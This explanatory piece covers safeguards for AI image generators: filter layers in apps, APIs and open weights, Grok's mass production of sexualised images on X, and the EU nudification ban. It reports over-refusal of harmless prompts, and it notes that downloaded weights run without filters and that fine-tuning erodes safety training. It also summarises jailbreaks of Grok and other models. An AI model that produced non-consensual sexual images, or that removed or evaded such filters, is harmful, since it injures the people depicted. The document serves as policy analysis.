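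Rare harm can be enough to justify a ban. Let p be the share of requests that would lead to harm, H the cost of that harm and V the value of an ordinary picture. A ban does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × V

If one request in a thousand leads to harm, the ban is worthwhile when the harm is more than 999 times as bad as losing an ordinary picture. A fake that swings an election or ruins somebody's reputation could plausibly be that bad. But the calculation assumes that the only options are banning everything and allowing everything. If other safeguards can stop most of the harmful requests, a smaller share of the remaining requests leads to harm, and the case for a ban weakens.

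The opt-out list is the weakest part of the policy. It protects only those who know about it and opt out, and people may not hear of it until a fake has spread. A private person whose photo somebody else uploads is even less likely to find the list in time. Asking for consent first would put the burden on the person who wants the picture.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 later in 2025, it did ask real people for permission first, through the cameo feature. It evidently didn't think its default for still pictures was safe enough for realistic video with sound.

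## Which layers remain in an app, an API and downloadable weights

OpenAI could require consent in Sora because it ran the app, the model and every check on its own servers. Companies also sell access to models through an API, where another business builds the product. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The same image model can have very different protection in the three settings:

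| Safeguard | Company's own app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless further training undoes it |
| Refusals by a chat model | Yes | Only if the customer uses one | Only if the user adds one |
| Checks on prompts and pictures | Company runs them | Company runs them, with some adjustable | User decides |
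| Account suspension | Against the user | Mainly against the customer | Impossible |
| Provenance marks | Company adds them | Company adds them | User decides |

Without the checks in the middle of the table, users would have seen about 25 times as many forbidden pictures in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode.

### Adjustable filters in an API

API requests still go to the company's servers, so the company can check them as it would in its own app. But it may know little about the person behind a request. If one user of a photo-editing app keeps asking for forbidden pictures, suspending the app's account would cut off everyone else who uses it. OpenAI's image API accepts an identifier for the end user, which helps only if the app sends a different one for each person.

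The same API has a moderation setting with a standard level and a less restrictive one called "low", which still leaves the filters on. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low* complain that the API blocks pictures that ChatGPT produces from the same text. One asked for six pictures of a goth-themed aerobics show and got none. The error message listed the category as sexual and the stage as output, so the developer could tell which layer had blocked the request.

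Another developer in the thread hadn't had the problem, and ChatGPT may have changed the prompt or happened to draw a milder picture. A few complaints aren't enough to establish that the API's filter is stricter, but they are consistent with the MOSSBench results, in which GPT-4o refused more harmless questions through the API than on the web.

Google has given developers more control over text. In 2025, they could use its Gemini API to set separate blocking thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous material, or turn off blocking in these categories. The thresholds applied to the probability of a violation, not its severity. Developers could not turn off protections against material that endangers children.

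API customers can also add their own layers. A homework app for children could run OpenAI's free moderation classifier on every picture and block any that score above a low threshold, while a site for medical students might accept anatomical pictures that the homework app would block. This flexibility is useful, but it makes an API's safety depend partly on customers the public may know nothing about.

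### What comes with Ideogram 4's weights

Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights became public in August 2022, came with software that included a safety checker. The checker compared each finished picture with a fixed list of mostly sexual concepts and replaced any picture that matched with a black image. It ran after the image model as a separate component, so users could remove it without changing how the model worked.

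Ideogram 4 has more protection inside the model. Ideogram released it on June 3, 2026, with 9.3 billion parameters and a non-commercial licence (Ideogram, 2026). The project's documentation, Ideogram's *Safety*, describes two measures built into the weights. Ideogram filtered several categories of sexual and other unsuitable pictures out of the training data, then used post-training to make such pictures less likely even when a prompt explicitly requests them.

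The documentation also describes two filters that are not part of the weights. Both use services from Hive, a moderation company. One checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and the other checks the finished picture. They work only if the person running the model supplies access keys for Hive.

Ideogram calls this an unsupported configuration and expects anyone who hosts the model to use these filters or equally strong ones. It has limited means of enforcing this. It says it may occasionally monitor public deployments and asks people to report violations by email, but that monitoring would not cover someone generating pictures privately on a home computer.

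Users don't need Ideogram's own software either. ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, supported Ideogram 4 on the day of its release and advertised that users could work without sending prompts to a closed API. This benefits designers with confidential drafts, but it also means that Ideogram's filter code may never run.

Safety training seems to remain in the downloaded weights, along with its mistakes. mflux-community's *ideogram-4-mflux-q8*, a version adapted for other software, warns that the model often rejects even innocuous prompts written as plain sentences and returns a flat grey image. Ideogram trained the model only on captions in a structured format, so a prompt's format, as well as its subject, seems to affect the result. In a discussion titled *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, a user complains about this kind of refusal. The grey image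 appears in software that Ideogram didn't write, and as a picture instead of an error message, so the model itself has probably learned to produce it.

Ideogram advertises that users can also fine-tune the weights. A design studio might do this to teach the model its house style. But fine-tuning can weaken safety training, because it changes the same weights. Filtering the original training data is harder to reverse, though someone with enough suitable pictures could teach the model part of what the developer left out. If testers later find a weakness, Ideogram can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

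### Grok's image editing on X

A company can run every layer in the table in its own app, but doesn't have to. Elon Musk's AI company xAI made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok had a public account. Users could ask that account to alter someone's photo, and Grok would post the result publicly.

X had some safeguards when these requests surged in late December 2025. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put people in revealing clothing. X also removed illegal posts and suspended accounts. But a request to put a stranger in a bikini could pass Grok's restrictions, and moderators could act only after the picture was public.

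On December 31, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an article in the New York Times, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many were sexualised:

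| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to detect women in the pictures and another to classify whether they were sexual images, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The estimates also cover slightly different dates, so they are closer than the totals suggest. Neither method could establish how many of the people shown had consented.

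The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few examples, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample were still on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still view the image.

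### X's restrictions, in order

X first relied on enforcement after the fact. On January 3, its safety team said that X removed illegal content and that users who prompted Grok to make such material risked suspension and legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the statement for blaming users and offering no change to Grok.

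On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images, but a paying user's request could be just as harmful as before. Payment records might help identify abusers.

On January 14, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. The German broadcaster DW reports that X also announced geoblocking, under which Grok would not generate pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where such pictures were illegal.

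X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times' requests for comment.

By January 22, restrictions on the public Grok account had led it to largely ignore requests for bikinis, although it still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue to generate sexual content in private.

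Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was still reporting on its inquiry nine months later in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

### What later tests found

TechSpot cited early reports that people could easily get around the January restriction. In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard got Grok to produce pictures of nude women and bloody body parts, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard's founder said the technique could probably be adapted to produce fakes of real people, but the article doesn't describe a test of that.

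When Axios tried the same prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed, which is possible because the same prompt can give a different result each time. Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, didn't respond to Axios. It warns in its terms of service that some features and prompts may lead to sexual or violent output.

Other products besides Grok had this problem. In October 2026, outside researchers obtained nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' summary of Ars Technica's coverage, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

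The Guardian found a different weakness the same month. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. The filters may have worked as their developers intended. If a company's rules define undressing by which body parts are exposed, a filter would treat removing a hijab like changing a hairstyle, though many women who wear one would regard it as a violation. A more accurate classifier wouldn't fix that unless the company also changed the rule.

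### The EU's ban on nudification

The Grok scandal helped produce an EU ban on AI "nudifier" apps. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported in May that lawmakers had agreed to it after worldwide outrage over Grok's pictures. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, as part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A developer may not put a system that generates such material on the EU market if either of these conditions holds:

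1. The system's purpose is to make this material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct known misuse.

The first condition covers dedicated nudification apps, and the second can cover a general image generator. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it intends to make the forbidden material with it, so an accidental nude picture doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of such users leaves out individuals acting for personal reasons, but criminal law may still apply to them.

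The regulation's introductory text lists measures that developers could use, including most of the layers in a modern safety stack: cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. No single measure is compulsory. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The ban sets no maximum failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how often safeguards may fail before they are inadequate.

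Open weights will probably cause the hardest cases. Leaving out Ideogram's access keys hardly seems like a significant technical modification, so a developer in Ideogram's position may have to show that the data filtering and post-training are adequate on their own. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of nude photographs looks much more like a significant modification. The introductory text says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a developer released the system, and specifically mentions open-source releases. This gives some leeway to a developer who can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

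The ban is broader than X's January restrictions in that it covers generating material, even if no one publishes it, so a private tool on a website is not exempt. It is narrower in that it does not cover fake pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, such as those that put a woman in a bikini, the kind of edit that made Grok notorious, or remove her hijab. The ban on non-consensual material also excludes cartoonish depictions, and it permits uses such as virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations when the person consents.

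The ban on child abuse material has an exception for people with a lawful defence under national law. The introductory text says this includes legitimate tests of whether a system complies, which may help with testing. Testers still need that national defence, so the exception doesn't create a general right to produce illegal images.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, according to Kitson (2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

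A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too soon to judge a law. In Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them in explicit videos, even though Apple's and Google's app stores prohibit such apps. When the companies removed some of them, the copies already on the test phones kept working.

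### Marks that stay with a picture

Once a picture leaves the product, the developer can no longer block it, but a provenance mark can still help people find out where it came from. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark, one of which is C2PA metadata, a signed record in the image file that can name the program that made the picture. If somebody alters the record, the signature no longer matches. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites remove metadata from uploads.

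The SynthID watermark is embedded in an image's pixels. Google DeepMind designed it to survive ordinary changes such as compression and cropping, so it can remain after the metadata is gone. OpenAI adds it to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API, so API customers don't have to add a mark themselves. With downloadable weights, a user can usually skip any marking step that runs after the image is generated.

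A case from October 2026 shows how a mark can be useful. President Trump posted photos of restoration work at the White House, and Google's detection tool labelled one of them "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news. The label alone would not show that the picture was misleading, since people also use AI to brighten a photo or remove a passer-by. Reddit users separately noticed structural inconsistencies in the picture.

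The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence. Let a be the share of pictures in some collection that come from AI, and r the share of those that still carry a detectable mark. If real photographs never carry one, the chance that an unmarked picture comes from AI is

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

If 30% of the pictures are AI-made and 60% of those have a detectable mark, an unmarked picture still has about a 15% chance of being AI-made. If 95% had a mark, the chance would be about 2%. A missing mark is therefore better evidence that a picture isn't AI-made when more developers use marks, including those whose models people run at home.

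Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required new generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and the grace period for older systems ended on December 2, Jarovsky reports. Fines for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The marks need only be as robust as is technically feasible, which is sensible because metadata is easily lost.

Marks work best against deception. A newsroom that detects one in a supposed photograph of an arrest can decide not to publish the image. Marks do much less for a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture, because the picture can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake, and she needs it taken down. A social network could use a mark to select uploads for closer inspection. Once a reviewer confirms that a picture is abusive, hash matching can find other copies whether or not the mark has survived.
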